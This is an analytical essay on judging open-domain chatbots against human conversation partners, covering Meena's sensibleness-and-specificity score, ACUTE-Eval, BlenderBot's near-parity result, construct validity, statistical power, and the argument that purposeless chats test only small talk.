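# Judging conversational AI against human partners: what open-ended comparisons measure, and what could replace them

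## What is compared, and what would make the comparison valid

Conversational AI is software that converses with people in ordinary language, usually through text. Some systems perform a single task, such as booking a table, and are fairly easy to grade because the user either gets a table or doesn't. An open-domain chatbot has to talk about whatever its user brings up, so there is no such outcome to check. Researchers have therefore often graded chatbots by comparing them with people. Participants talk with a chatbot or a person, and judges say which partner is better or sounds more human. The human partners' score under this procedure is the human baseline, and the chatbot's score is hard to interpret without it.

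Researchers often leave the conversation open, giving participants no topic, task or purpose. Critics reply that strangers then mostly make small talk, which is only one speech event (a kind of conversation shaped by what people are doing together, such as gossiping or making plans). They add that these strangers lack the common ground of partners who both know why they are talking. The critics also doubt that the human side always competes on equal terms, and point out that a partner can sound human and still converse badly. How much these objections matter depends on what a study did, and studies differ a great deal.

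### The choices behind a comparison

What such a study measures depends on who talks with whom, what the participants are told beforehand, whether they know what they are talking to, who does the judging, and what question the judges answer. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), for example, crowd workers, hired online for small paid jobs, talked one-to-one about anything they liked with a partner they knew from the start was a chatbot. The chatbot opened with "Hi!", the conversation ran for 14 to 28 turns, and the workers marked each of the chatbot's replies as sensible or not and as specific or not.

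The judge can be a third party who reads conversations without taking part in them, and who can compare many in the time it takes to hold one. *ConvApparel* (2026) describes a version in which judges read two conversations and pick out the simulated one. Judges can also read self-chat, in which a model plays both sides. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, found that self-chat gave much the same results as chats with people for most systems, but not all.

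Researchers must also choose whether anyone converses with the machine at all. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) defines static evaluation as evaluation in which the evaluators never interact with the system. Researchers take a stretch of human conversation from an existing collection, have the system write the next reply, and show the result to evaluators. In interactive evaluation, the evaluator chats with the system and then rates it. Finch and Choi surveyed 20 papers on open-domain systems from 2018 to 2020 and found that 16 used static evaluation and only two used interactive evaluation.

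Static evaluation is cheap, but the judge sees only one machine reply, added to a conversation that people wrote. The machine never has to build on its own earlier replies. Roller and colleagues point out that judges therefore won't notice if a model repeats itself from turn to turn, a habit people strongly dislike. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), a report on a research competition, lists other qualities that only live conversation reveals, including consistency, depth on a topic and recovery from errors.

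In a mixed design such as ACUTE-Eval, which Roller and colleagues describe, one group of people chats with the systems, and third-party judges then read two whole conversations side by side and choose the better partner. The common alternative to this pairwise comparison is a score, typically from 1 to 5. Roller and colleagues list several problems with scores: people are unreliable at placing things on an absolute scale, the first system a judge sees affects the ratings of later ones, and the pool of judges changes over time, so researchers have to rate the old systems again alongside the new one. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this, but it can't show whether either partner was any good, because judges pick the better one even when both conversations are dull.

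### Turing's game, and three questions that people run together

The best-known of these designs is the imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before. The human baseline in the original game is therefore the man's success at deceiving the interrogator.

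Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats these figures as adjustable parameters of the prediction, though many people have since treated them as the pass mark. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, records two rival scoring rules. Under one, the machine has to beat chance at passing for the human; under the other, its performance is compared with the man's. Proudfoot also describes a 1952 version in which a jury questions one hidden player at a time. Turing saw a weakness in this version, because jurors who dread being fooled might answer "machine" every time without much thought.

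In Turing's game, judges try to tell a machine from a person, and the machine has to deceive them. Each round has a right answer. Ratings of how human a partner sounds instead record an impression, and a judge may know that her partner is a chatbot and still rate it highly for human-likeness. Whether people prefer the machine to a person, or find it more engaging in the sense that they would like to go on talking with it, is a third question. Roller and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted an agent that people would on average prefer to a human partner, and that they did not want to fool anyone.

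Judgments of which partner seems more human and which is preferred can differ. In *HAL* (2026), participants chatted with two models side by side and said which felt more human, for a total of 326 comparisons. When asked how they had decided, 24 of 55 mentioned natural conversation, 22 brevity, 18 telltale signs of AI writing such as the long dash, and 17 replies that were too polite or formal. Several of these criteria have little to do with being good company, so people could prefer a partner for its courteous and thorough answers even if those answers made it seem less human.

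Researchers have not always kept these questions apart. Finch and Choi found 21 differently named rating dimensions in their survey, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. When they reduced the list to eight, they folded "humanness" into overall "quality" because researchers had used both words to ask for an overall judgment. That may well be an accurate reading of those papers, but it assumes that humanness and quality are the same thing, which critics of human-likeness deny.

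### Construct validity, reliability and confounds

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If judges are asked to rate how engaging a chat was, and they give longer replies higher ratings whatever the replies contain, then the ratings partly measure length.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. It treats each one as a chain from a phenomenon that researchers care about, to a task that stands in for it, to a metric that scores the task, to a claim that rests on the score. A validity argument has to defend every link. The paper's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

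Bean and colleagues then look for other things that could affect the score. One is reading comprehension, so they would measure how much of it each problem requires. Another is arithmetic slips. The makers of GSM8K gave their model a calculator for this reason, and Bean and colleagues would go further by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Models also do markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, which suggests that some of the original problems were in their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that claiming it measures "logical reasoning" requires further argument.

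An open chat test has the same chain. The phenomenon might be "being a good conversational partner", the task ten minutes with a stranger and no set topic, and the metric the share of judges who prefer the machine. The claim might be that the machine converses as well as a person. The metric looks reasonable for ten-minute chats with strangers, but extending the result to conversation in general needs its own argument, and having many judges doesn't help justify that step.

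The phenomenon being measured is also vague. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers often jump from a broad idea straight to a measuring instrument without writing down an explicit definition. Judges then supply their own definitions. If one rewards wit and another listening, the average of their ratings measures neither. Wallach and colleagues add that validity depends on context, so researchers have to check an instrument again when they move it to a new setting.

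Part of the argument can be numerical. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out a standard model from psychology:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of observed scores, *f* the hidden qualities behind them, *L* a table of how strongly each score depends on each quality, and *e* the error. If two survey questions both measure engagingness, their scores should both depend on it and rise and fall together, which is called convergent validity. Scores on a question about something else, such as factual accuracy, should depend less on engagingness, which is called discriminant validity. If the scores on all the questions rise and fall together, researchers cannot claim to have measured engagingness rather than general goodwill towards the partner.

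*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) studied people's use of language models for emotional support. Its questions about two kinds of empathy and about anthropomorphism (how human the system seems) all fell on a single dimension, which the researchers named Humanlikeness. They conclude that users form one overall impression, which may be true. The result also means that a high "empathy" score from a similar survey might mostly reflect how human the system felt.

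Reliability is a different property. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when it is repeated or made by another judge. If one reader calls a chat warm and another calls it cold, a single rating is weak evidence of how warm the chat was. Human ratings of chat have often been unreliable. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), judges saw pairs of single replies and chose the better one for quality, fluency, relatedness and empathy. They disagreed so much that the researchers called the method noisy and unreliable. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) report in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* that recent competitions had abandoned their live ratings for the same reason. They then developed a method of live human rating that they found highly reliable at low cost, so human ratings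 are not inherently unreliable.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used several language models to judge supportive conversations. The models' ratings correlated well with one another, at about 0.62 to 0.85 (1 would be perfect agreement), but their correlation with ratings from participants in real support conversations was about 0.40. People's agreement with each other on such ratings tops out at about 0.45, so the models had little room to do better.

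A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. If the chatbot answers in two seconds and the human partner takes forty, people may prefer the chatbot for its speed. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a confounded pilot study of sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. In the pilot's 14 conversations, some by human consultants and some by an AI, higher quality scores went with worse sales. But the researchers had drawn the human conversations from completed sales and picked the AI conversations for high engagement. When they scored 60 conversations that were all by human consultants, higher quality went with better sales, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.27).

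### Why "no difference found" does not mean "equal"

Suppose that 100 judges each compare a chatbot with a person, and 49 prefer the chatbot. A statistical test would find no significant difference from an even split, but this does not show that the chatbot is as good as a person.

For a share *p* from *n* independent judgments, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.49 × 0.51/100), or about 0.05. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with any true preference from roughly 39% to 59%. That range includes both a clear defeat for the chatbot, with 40% of people preferring it, and a clear win, with 58%. If the true figure were 40%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of both these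 failures, missing a real effect and producing an estimate too imprecise to trust.

To support a claim of equality, researchers have to state beforehand how large a gap they consider negligible, then collect enough judgments for the whole margin of error to fit inside it. If they choose five points either way and the result is again 49%, they need about 600 judgments. They need more if a few judges each supply many of them, because a judge who leans one way tends to do so every time.

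Few researchers do this. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Roller and colleagues cite a model whose image captions people preferred to human captions 49.5% of the time, and call this close to matching human performance on engagement and relevance. Several thousand judgments would be enough to support that description, but 100 would not. *MirrorBench* (2026), which uses language models to compare simulated users with real ones, interprets a preference gap near zero as "indistinguishable", but that conclusion requires a narrow margin as well as a small gap. Roller and colleagues also note that 1-to-5 ratings often fail to separate systems that do differ, so a researcher who uses them can easily find "no difference" between such systems.

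In a pairwise preference test, a score of 50% means that judges rate the machine and the human equally. When judges instead meet one partner at a time and say "human" or "machine", the machine has to be called human as often as real people are. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises one recent test in which that rate was only 67% for real people.

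## The case for the human partner as the yardstick

Roller and colleagues at Facebook AI Research aimed to build a "superhuman" chatbot, meaning one that people would on average prefer to a human partner. People would have to enjoy talking to it more, but it wouldn't have to be wiser or better informed than a person. The researchers thought this was a simpler problem than passing a Turing test, presumably because the chatbot wouldn't have to pass as human.

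### Why bring a person into it

Roller and colleagues start their argument from the fact that open conversation has no outcome to check. They point out that systems built for narrow tasks had not carried over to new domains or to open chat, so a good score on one task would be weak evidence about a chatbot meant for every topic.

Automatic scoring doesn't solve this problem. The usual metrics, borrowed from fields such as machine translation, count how many words a reply shares with a reference reply. Roller and colleagues give the example of the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share almost no words. They cite several studies in which word-overlap scores tracked human judgment poorly. Some researchers have instead trained programs to predict human ratings. But a developer can generate many candidate replies and send whichever one the program rates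 highest, which makes the metric part of the chatbot and no longer an independent check on it.

Researchers could also measure what users do. One measure in the Alexa Prize, a chatbot competition, was how many turns a conversation lasted before the user gave up. But a chatbot that keeps asking for clarification will have longer conversations while annoying its users, and one that messages people first will bring more of them back whether or not they like it. Roller and colleagues worried that such measures reward habit-forming behaviour more than good conversation.

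That leaves human judgment, and researchers preferred comparisons to scores for the reasons given earlier. Judges can compare one chatbot with another, but that only ranks the chatbots. Comparing a chatbot with a person measures it against a level that readers already understand, without anyone having to define good conversation first. This is probably the best argument for the human yardstick, and Google's evaluation of its chatbot Meena illustrates it.

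### Meena and the 86% mark

Meena was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, which Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* describes how its developers scored each reply. A crowd worker first judged whether the reply made sense in context, and was told to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, the worker then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. Replies that didn't make sense were automatically counted as not specific. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific.

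The two percentages are the chatbot's sensibleness and specificity, and their plain average is the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA:

SSA = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

The second question is needed because a chatbot can score well on the first with bland replies. To show this, the developers built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. They judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, against 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the two scores gives GenericBot 35% and DialoGPT 51%, which correctly ranks DialoGPT higher.

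These figures come from replies to a fixed set of short written exchanges. In the live conversations, the human baseline came from company volunteers chatting with one another.

| Partner | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | – | – | 79% |
| Meena, best end-to-end version | – | – | 72% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
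| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

The top row shows that people fell well short of 100% themselves, mostly because a quarter of what they wrote wasn't specific. They ran out of ideas, or didn't know or care much about the topic. Without that row, a reader might measure Meena's 79% against 100% and think it had a fifth of the way to go.

A chatbot could score above the human baseline of 86% by being specific in every reply, which people are not. Doing so would make it less like a human. SSA therefore works as a measure of human-likeness only below the human level, and even there two partners can reach the same average with quite different mixtures of sensibleness and specificity.

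The end-to-end version is the trained network on its own. The developers raised the score from 72% to 79% by changing only how they selected the network's replies. Restricting each word to the 40 most likely candidates brought the score to 74%. Most of the remaining gain came from a rule that discarded replies repeating an earlier turn, a fault that had appeared in about a third of the end-to-end version's conversations.

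### How far to trust SSA

The developers checked SSA by asking workers more directly whether each reply in the fixed exchanges looked like one a human might give. Across the systems, SSA correlated closely with the share of replies labelled "human-like", with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a straight-line fit on one measure accounted for 96% of the variation in the other. They kept SSA anyway because they thought its questions were more objective and easier for workers to understand, and because it penalises dull replies.

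An R² of 0.96 is impressive, but each data point is a whole system, and the systems ranged from poor chatbots to people. Most sensible measures of quality would probably rise together over so wide a range. The workers also judged single replies to exchanges of one to three turns. So the result is good evidence that SSA could rank the chatbots of 2020, but weaker evidence that it could measure how close a very good chatbot had come to a person.

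Individual workers often disagreed, with agreement of 76% on sensibleness and 66% on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.42 and 0.30. The developers considered this reasonable for subjective questions because they only used averages over many replies. Those averages were stable. When the developers evaluated the same version of Meena seven times, with fresh replies each time, the standard deviation of its SSA was 2 points on the fixed exchanges and 1 point in live conversation. A single label is therefore weak evidence about a single reply, but the seven-point gap between Meena and people is too large to be noise of this kind.

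Another attraction of SSA was its close correlation with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text and which training reduces directly. Across versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in live SSA. The developers suggested that a model might reach human-level SSA if they could lower perplexity further. If so, ordinary training would bring models closer to a human partner's score, and no one would need to specify what makes a good conversation.

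### Two conversations side by side

SSA raters are never asked which partner they would rather talk to. Judges do answer that question in an earlier test, *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), the two-stage method described above, in which they compare two saved conversations. The screen highlights the two speakers to be judged and greys out their chat partners' lines, which judges are supposed to ignore. To add a human baseline, researchers include a conversation between two people and highlight one of them.

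Li and colleagues chose their questions with unusual care. They tested each of 13 wordings on about 20 judges, who compared a human conversation with one from a weak, repetitive chatbot, and kept the wordings that produced the most agreement. For engagingness, they chose "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", with 87.5% agreement, and for human-likeness, "Which speaker sounds more human?", with 76.9%. They also chose questions about which speaker was more interesting and which more knowledgeable. Wording affected agreement, which was 86.7% for the best question about interest but only 69.6% when judges were asked which speaker was "more boring to talk to".

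With 20 judges, though, one person changing their mind moves the figure by five points, so the gaps between the better wordings mean little. Li and colleagues also tested each wording on just one hand-picked pair of conversations per task, with an obvious difference between them. They acknowledge that high agreement doesn't guarantee that judges understood a question as intended.

The researchers also had each worker judge only a few comparisons, so that no one person could sway the result. The first comparison was a check that paired a human conversation with one from a weak chatbot. The researchers discarded the work of anyone who preferred the chatbot or who never gave a reason for their choices.

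In the main experiment, judges compared seven chatbots and people, all of whom had chatted in character using short invented biographies. People beat every chatbot on the engagingness question, but two of the wins were narrow, with people preferred 52% and 53% of the time. The chatbot that lost by 53% to 47% was a retrieval system, which picked its replies from a stock of existing ones. Such a system came this close in 2019, which suggests that near-parity in this format is easier to reach than it sounds.

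The evidence that comparisons work better than scores is more mixed than the argument for them implies. On a second set of conversations, in which one speaker had access to Wikipedia, the side-by-side test showed significant differences in eight pairings and the older scores in six. For engagingness in the first set, scores existed for nine pairings and showed significant differences in five. The side-by-side test showed them in only three of the nine when the chatbots had talked with people, but in all nine when they had talked with themselves.

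Self-chat is also much cheaper, and it ranked the chatbots in the same order as the human chats did, except for a system from the company Hugging Face. That system ranked in the middle when it talked with people, but it quickly degenerated when it talked to itself and lost to every other system. People had evidently been keeping its conversations on track. Li and colleagues recommend self-chat for early experiments only.

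### BlenderBot's 49%

Results from Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot seemed to bring the goal within reach. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) collected 100 conversations with each version, all at least 14 turns long and with no set topic. Judges compared these with the conversations Google had published for Meena. They found the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot more engaging in 75% of comparisons and more human-sounding in 65%. Google had withheld some toxic conversations, which may have affected the comparison. An outside group, Li, Arnold and colleagues (2021), repeated it in *LEGOEval* with 114 data points and got similar results, 72% for engagingness and 68% for sounding human.

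BlenderBot's developers also compared it with Google's human conversations. When asked whom they would choose for a long conversation (the engagingness question), judges preferred BlenderBot 49% of the time and the people 51%. These figures don't measure whether BlenderBot sounded as human as the people did.

The developers also don't state how many judgments lie behind the 49%. Their self-chat comparisons used about 140 each, and the significance marks in their results allow a rough estimate for this one. In comparisons with the same human conversations, they mark a 37–63 split as significant at the 1% level and leave a 42–58 split unmarked. If every version received about the same number of judgments, that number was between 100 and 300, which gives the 49% a 95% margin of 6 to 10 points either way. The data are therefore consistent with both a slight win for BlenderBot and a clear loss.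 There were too few judgments to establish equality to within five points, which would take about 600.

The meaning of "preferred to a human partner" also depends on which people are chosen, because some are more engaging than others. Against conversations between crowd workers, the same BlenderBot won 56% to 44%, again without reaching significance. Google's volunteers beat the crowd workers by the same margin.

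In this test, judges preferred the people to Meena 72% to 28%, although Meena's SSA was only seven points below theirs. Sensible and specific replies evidently aren't enough to make people want to talk to a chatbot for long, and a chatbot can score close to the human level on one measure and far from it on another.

Setting a minimum reply length greatly improved BlenderBot's results against human partners. Without a minimum, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's replies averaged 9.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), and judges preferred it to people only 21% of the time. When the developers required at least 20 tokens per reply, they preferred it 49% of the time. The people in Google's conversations averaged 18 tokens per reply.

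Judges may simply have been rewarding length. The developers thought short replies seem dull and uninterested. People who chatted with the wordier version also wrote more, which the developers took as a sign of engagement. In self-chat tests, a minimum of 40 tokens did no better against the unrestricted model than a minimum of 20, so judges weren't rewarding every extra word. But nobody tested replies padded with empty words, so it is hard to say how much of the jump from 21% to 49% came from better conversation.

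BlenderBot's results also weakened the hope that lower perplexity would close the gap with human partners. The 9.4-billion-parameter version had lower perplexity than the 2.7-billion-parameter version, but judges found it less engaging. They preferred it to people in 45% of comparisons and to the smaller version in 44% of direct comparisons.

Roller and colleagues wrote that they did not believe they were nearly as close to solving open conversation as the 49% suggested, and they explained why their test had missed the problems. In 100 conversations, BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of utterances. A judge who reads one short conversation cannot notice this repetition, though anyone who talked with BlenderBot every day soon would. When the developers trained a version to avoid the phrases it overused, the count fell to 60,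 but judges' preference for it over people stayed about the same, at 48%. BlenderBot could also take in only the last 128 tokens of a conversation and remembered nothing from earlier conversations, but these limits matter little in a single chat of 14 turns.

These faults are specific to this test, and a defender of the human yardstick can accept them all and ask for longer or repeated conversations. The developers tried conversations of 28 turns and found no significant drop in the second half. They concluded that the conversations needed to be even longer, or that judges had to read each one as a whole, which becomes demanding for someone who didn't take part in it.

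### What became of the goal

Evaluations of conversational AI in 2026 still include people, but rarely in the role that Facebook's researchers gave them. Much of the recent work concerns voice, especially full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. *Human or Machine?* (2026) uses the most traditional human comparison, a Turing test. It collected 2,968 judgments on conversations involving nine voice systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed. The test measures whether listeners can tell a system from a person, a question that Facebook's researchers had expressly set aside.

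*Distributional Metrics for Evaluating Spoken Conversational Systems* (Bokkahalli Satish, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses human conversation as a reference point. The study used 296 conversations between people and four commercial voice systems, and 76 between two people, all in set scenarios. Listeners cast 1,026 votes on which of the AI systems sounded more human. The human conversations served as the reference in a separate calculation, which measures features such as speaking rate and the gaps between turns. It scores a system by how closely the spread of each feature matches that in successful human conversations rather than middling ones. A score of 100 matches the successful conversations, and 0 matches the middling ones. On speaking rate, people scored 59.2 and the AI systems 46.6.

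This method is inexpensive and shows developers what to fix, but a system can resemble people in measurable ways without being liked. The combined score ranked five of the six pairs of systems in the same order as the listeners did, but for individual pairs of conversations, its correlation with listeners' preferences was only 0.22.

Other evaluations have no human rival. In *HAL*, the 2026 text study described earlier, participants chose which of two models felt more human. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaced the human judges with a language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, which compared a voice model before and after additional training. It chose the newer version in 264 of 383 conversations from one collection and the older in 117. The developers learned from this that their training had helped, but not how the model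 would fare against a person.

Some tests are also replacing the person who talks with the machine. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), an automated examiner talks with the voice model and a language model grades the result. On 120 sessions, its grades correlated with those of human annotators at 0.59 to 0.69, depending on the quality graded. The researchers call this grading a reliable proxy. That may be true for instruction following, where agreement was among the strongest, but *Human or Machine?* found that off-the-shelf AI models were unreliable judges of whether a speaker was human.

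None of these evaluations measures whether people would rather talk to the machine than to another person. The difficulty of arranging human partners is probably part of the reason. Roller and colleagues had already found that pairing two people for a live online game was slow enough to make users give up. A developer choosing between two versions of a model also has no immediate need to compare either one with a human.

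Replacing the human chat partner with a machine also has a drawback. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had full-duplex models talk with one another, varying each model's partner and the role that partner played. A model's score depended on its partner's behaviour and the structure of the task as well as on the model itself. A test with one fixed examiner therefore measures how well a model talks with that examiner, much as self-chat measured how well the Hugging Face system talked with itself.

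## The case that talk without a purpose tests only small talk

Facebook's researchers set out to build a chatbot that people would prefer to a human partner "in open conversation", but they didn't say what the conversation would be for. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) argue that this omission implies that conversing is one general skill, which can be measured without regard to the situation. They deny that conversation can be separated from its situation in this way.

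Skantze and Doğruöz argue that people converse by relying on what they already share, including an understanding of why they are talking. Human conversation is varied, they say, because people talk in many specific situations and for many reasons. They conclude that removing the situation and the reason, in the hope of freeing participants to talk about anything, narrows the range of talk. They call this the open-domain paradox.

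The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. Participants who start without a purpose could think of one, such as asking for advice or starting an argument. Skantze and Doğruöz must also assume that participants mostly won't do this, and only evidence can settle whether that is true.

### What partners share before they start

Skantze and Doğruöz take their account of common ground from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who distinguished communal from personal common ground. Communal common ground comes from sharing a nationality, profession, language or other community. Two English teachers from different countries can expect each other to know what a past participle is, and two people from the same culture know how a restaurant visit goes. Personal common ground comes from what two particular people have seen and done together. Strangers who chat anonymously have some communal common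 ground, if only a language, but almost no personal common ground.

According to Clark's principle of least collaborative effort, partners use their common ground to minimise the joint effort of understanding each other. For example, someone at the shop can understand a flatmate's one-word text, "Milk?" Outsiders can find such talk hard to follow. Skantze and Doğruöz cite research in which transcribers struggled to write down conversations between children and their carers because the transcribers lacked the pairs' common ground. Third-party judges of chatbot conversations are outsiders too, so they might well underrate partners who understand each other in few words.

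The part of common ground that matters most to the argument is the joint activity, or what the partners think they are doing together. The linguist Stephen Levinson introduced the idea of an activity type, which *Activity Types and Genres* (Archer, Jagodziński and Jagodziński, 2021) describes as a culturally recognised activity with a goal and limits on what participants may appropriately contribute. Job interviews, dinner parties and small talk between friends are examples. Knowing the activity also helps people work out what a remark means. "Where were you on Tuesday night?" is friendly interest from someone catching up with a friend, but close to an accusation from a lawyer cross-examining a witness. A partner who doesn't know the activity can understand every word and still reply badly.

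Small talk has a purpose too, even if only to pass the time or avoid seeming rude. Two strangers at a bus stop both know they are making small talk, which tells them roughly what they can bring up. Skantze and Doğruöz think an open chatbot evaluation provides even less context, and compare it to being connected at random with a stranger, with no idea what the conversation is supposed to be about.

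### Kinds of conversation

To describe the variety of human talk, Skantze and Doğruöz use a taxonomy that the communication researchers Daena Goldsmith and Leslie Baxter published in 1996. For one week, 48 university students kept diaries of their conversations. Goldsmith and Baxter identified a set of speech events from the 903 entries. Doğruöz and Skantze (2021) sorted these events into three groups in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*

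| Group | Speech event | What the people are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Informal or superficial talk | Small talk | Passing time and avoiding rudeness |
| | Gossip | Discussing someone who isn't there |
| | Catching up | Telling each other what has happened since they last spoke |
| Involving talk | Talking about problems | One describes a problem and the other tries to help |
| | Breaking bad news | One tells the other something bad |
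| | Making up | Apologising after letting someone down |
| Goal-directed talk | Making plans | Arranging to meet or do something together |
| | Asking a favour | Getting someone to do something |
| | Persuading | Convincing someone to do something |

Doğruöz and Skantze report 39 speech events but list only 29. The list reflects student life, with bedtime talk and talk about class assignments but no job interviews or medical consultations. They acknowledge that other people, or a longer study, might have produced different categories. But for their purpose, the list only has to show that small talk is one activity among many.

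### Any topic is not the same as any activity

The word "domain" can refer to a topic, such as travel or sport, or to an activity, such as planning or gossiping. In an example from Skantze and Doğruöz, someone can ask a friend about a trip to Paris, ask what to see there, or start planning a trip there together. The topic is travel each time, but the activity differs.

Developers mostly used "open-domain" to mean open to many topics. Meena's developers defined an open-domain chatbot as one that can converse "on any topic". In *Conversational AI*, Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018) measured the "domain coverage" of chatbots in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams, by how widely each chatbot's conversations ranged over sports, politics, entertainment, fashion and technology. A chatbot could score well by exchanging opinions with strangers about all five topics, without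 ever making a plan or breaking bad news.

If a chatbot only makes small talk, that undermines the claim that it converses as well as a person, because people use conversation for much more than exchanging opinions. The chatbot may still be able to discuss any topic. Skantze and Doğruöz don't think one partner should have to handle every combination of topic and activity. A human travel agent, for example, will discuss the cost of a trip to Egypt but probably won't help a customer decide which souvenir to buy.

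### What participants heard or read beforehand

Skantze and Doğruöz cite the instructions for Meena, the Alexa Prize and LaMDA, a later Google chatbot, to show how little guidance participants get. Meena's crowd workers had "no expectation or instructions about domain or topic".

When Alexa users said "Alexa, let's chat", Amazon connected them to one of the competing chatbots without telling them which. Users received almost no other instructions, though Skantze and Doğruöz write that they received none. They could choose a topic by saying "let's chat about" followed by the topic, and they heard a short welcome. In May 2017, the welcome said that universities were building the chatbots and that users should say "stop" when they were done. It gave them no reason to talk beyond trying out a chatbot.

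By the end of the semifinals, the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, far short of the competition's goal of 20 minutes. This fits Skantze and Doğruöz's suspicion that people see little point in a conversation without a purpose. But poor replies alone could explain why people left so soon. Amazon's analysts judged between 21% and 29% of the chatbots' replies during the semifinals to be incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate.

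LaMDA is a weaker example than Skantze and Doğruöz suggest. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) did tell participants to begin with "any topic you want to talk about" and that "Anything is fair game." They also told participants not to reveal any real personal information, which ruled out an obvious way of building personal common ground. But these instructions come from the work on LaMDA's safety, and participants in other sessions had to raise sensitive topics or try to provoke the chatbot. To measure the quality of LaMDA's replies, Thoppilan and colleagues reused the fixed written exchanges from the Meena study, so those scores didn't come from open conversation.

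### Sorting the Meena conversations

Doğruöz and Skantze had already checked what kind of talk an open set-up produces. In their 2021 study, two annotators working independently read the first 50 conversations with Meena that Google had published, and the first 50 between two people from the same evaluation. They labelled each conversation with a main speech event and could add a second.

Both annotators chose small talk as the main event in 44 of the 50 Meena conversations and 49 of the 50 human conversations. Of the other six Meena conversations, they agreed on joking around for one, disagreed about three, and left two unclassified because these resembled a Turing test. The usual second label was getting to know someone, which at least one annotator gave to 14 of the Meena conversations and 30 of the human ones.

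Conversations between two people were slightly less varied than conversations with Meena. If people had stuck to small talk with Meena because they thought a chatbot couldn't manage anything else, or because Meena kept steering them back to it, the human conversations should have been more varied. The volunteers presumably gossip, complain and ask favours in ordinary life, so they didn't lack the ability to go beyond small talk. Both sets of conversations had the same set-up, in which researchers asked people to chat and gave them nothing in particular to chat about.

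The result also affects the human baseline, because the people whose conversations set it were making small talk. Meena's developers hoped to reach the SSA of those conversations, and BlenderBot nearly tied with the same conversations.

### Other explanations for the small talk

The set-up was unusual in other ways besides the missing purpose. The participants typed, they were presumably strangers, and a conversation could end after seven messages from each partner. Strangers can't reminisce or catch up, and few people would raise a serious personal problem within seven messages. When Doğruöz and Skantze later picked out the speech events that two strangers could plausibly have in a text chat, they kept only 16. Even participants with a purpose would therefore have had far fewer speech events to choose from.

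Comparing human partners with Meena can't separate these causes, because both had much the same set-up. To do that, researchers would need to give some pairs of strangers a purpose and others none, and hold everything else constant. The closest study to this is a pilot with BlenderBot in the same paper, in which a tester followed the researchers' instructions to make plans with a stranger and ask for favours. That suggests a purpose can be enough to change a short conversation between strangers.

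Shared background doesn't seem to be enough to get people past small talk. The human pairs were Google volunteers who shared an employer and probably much else, yet they still made small talk. This fits the argument's emphasis on joint activity, but it also means that "lack of common ground" describes the problem too broadly.

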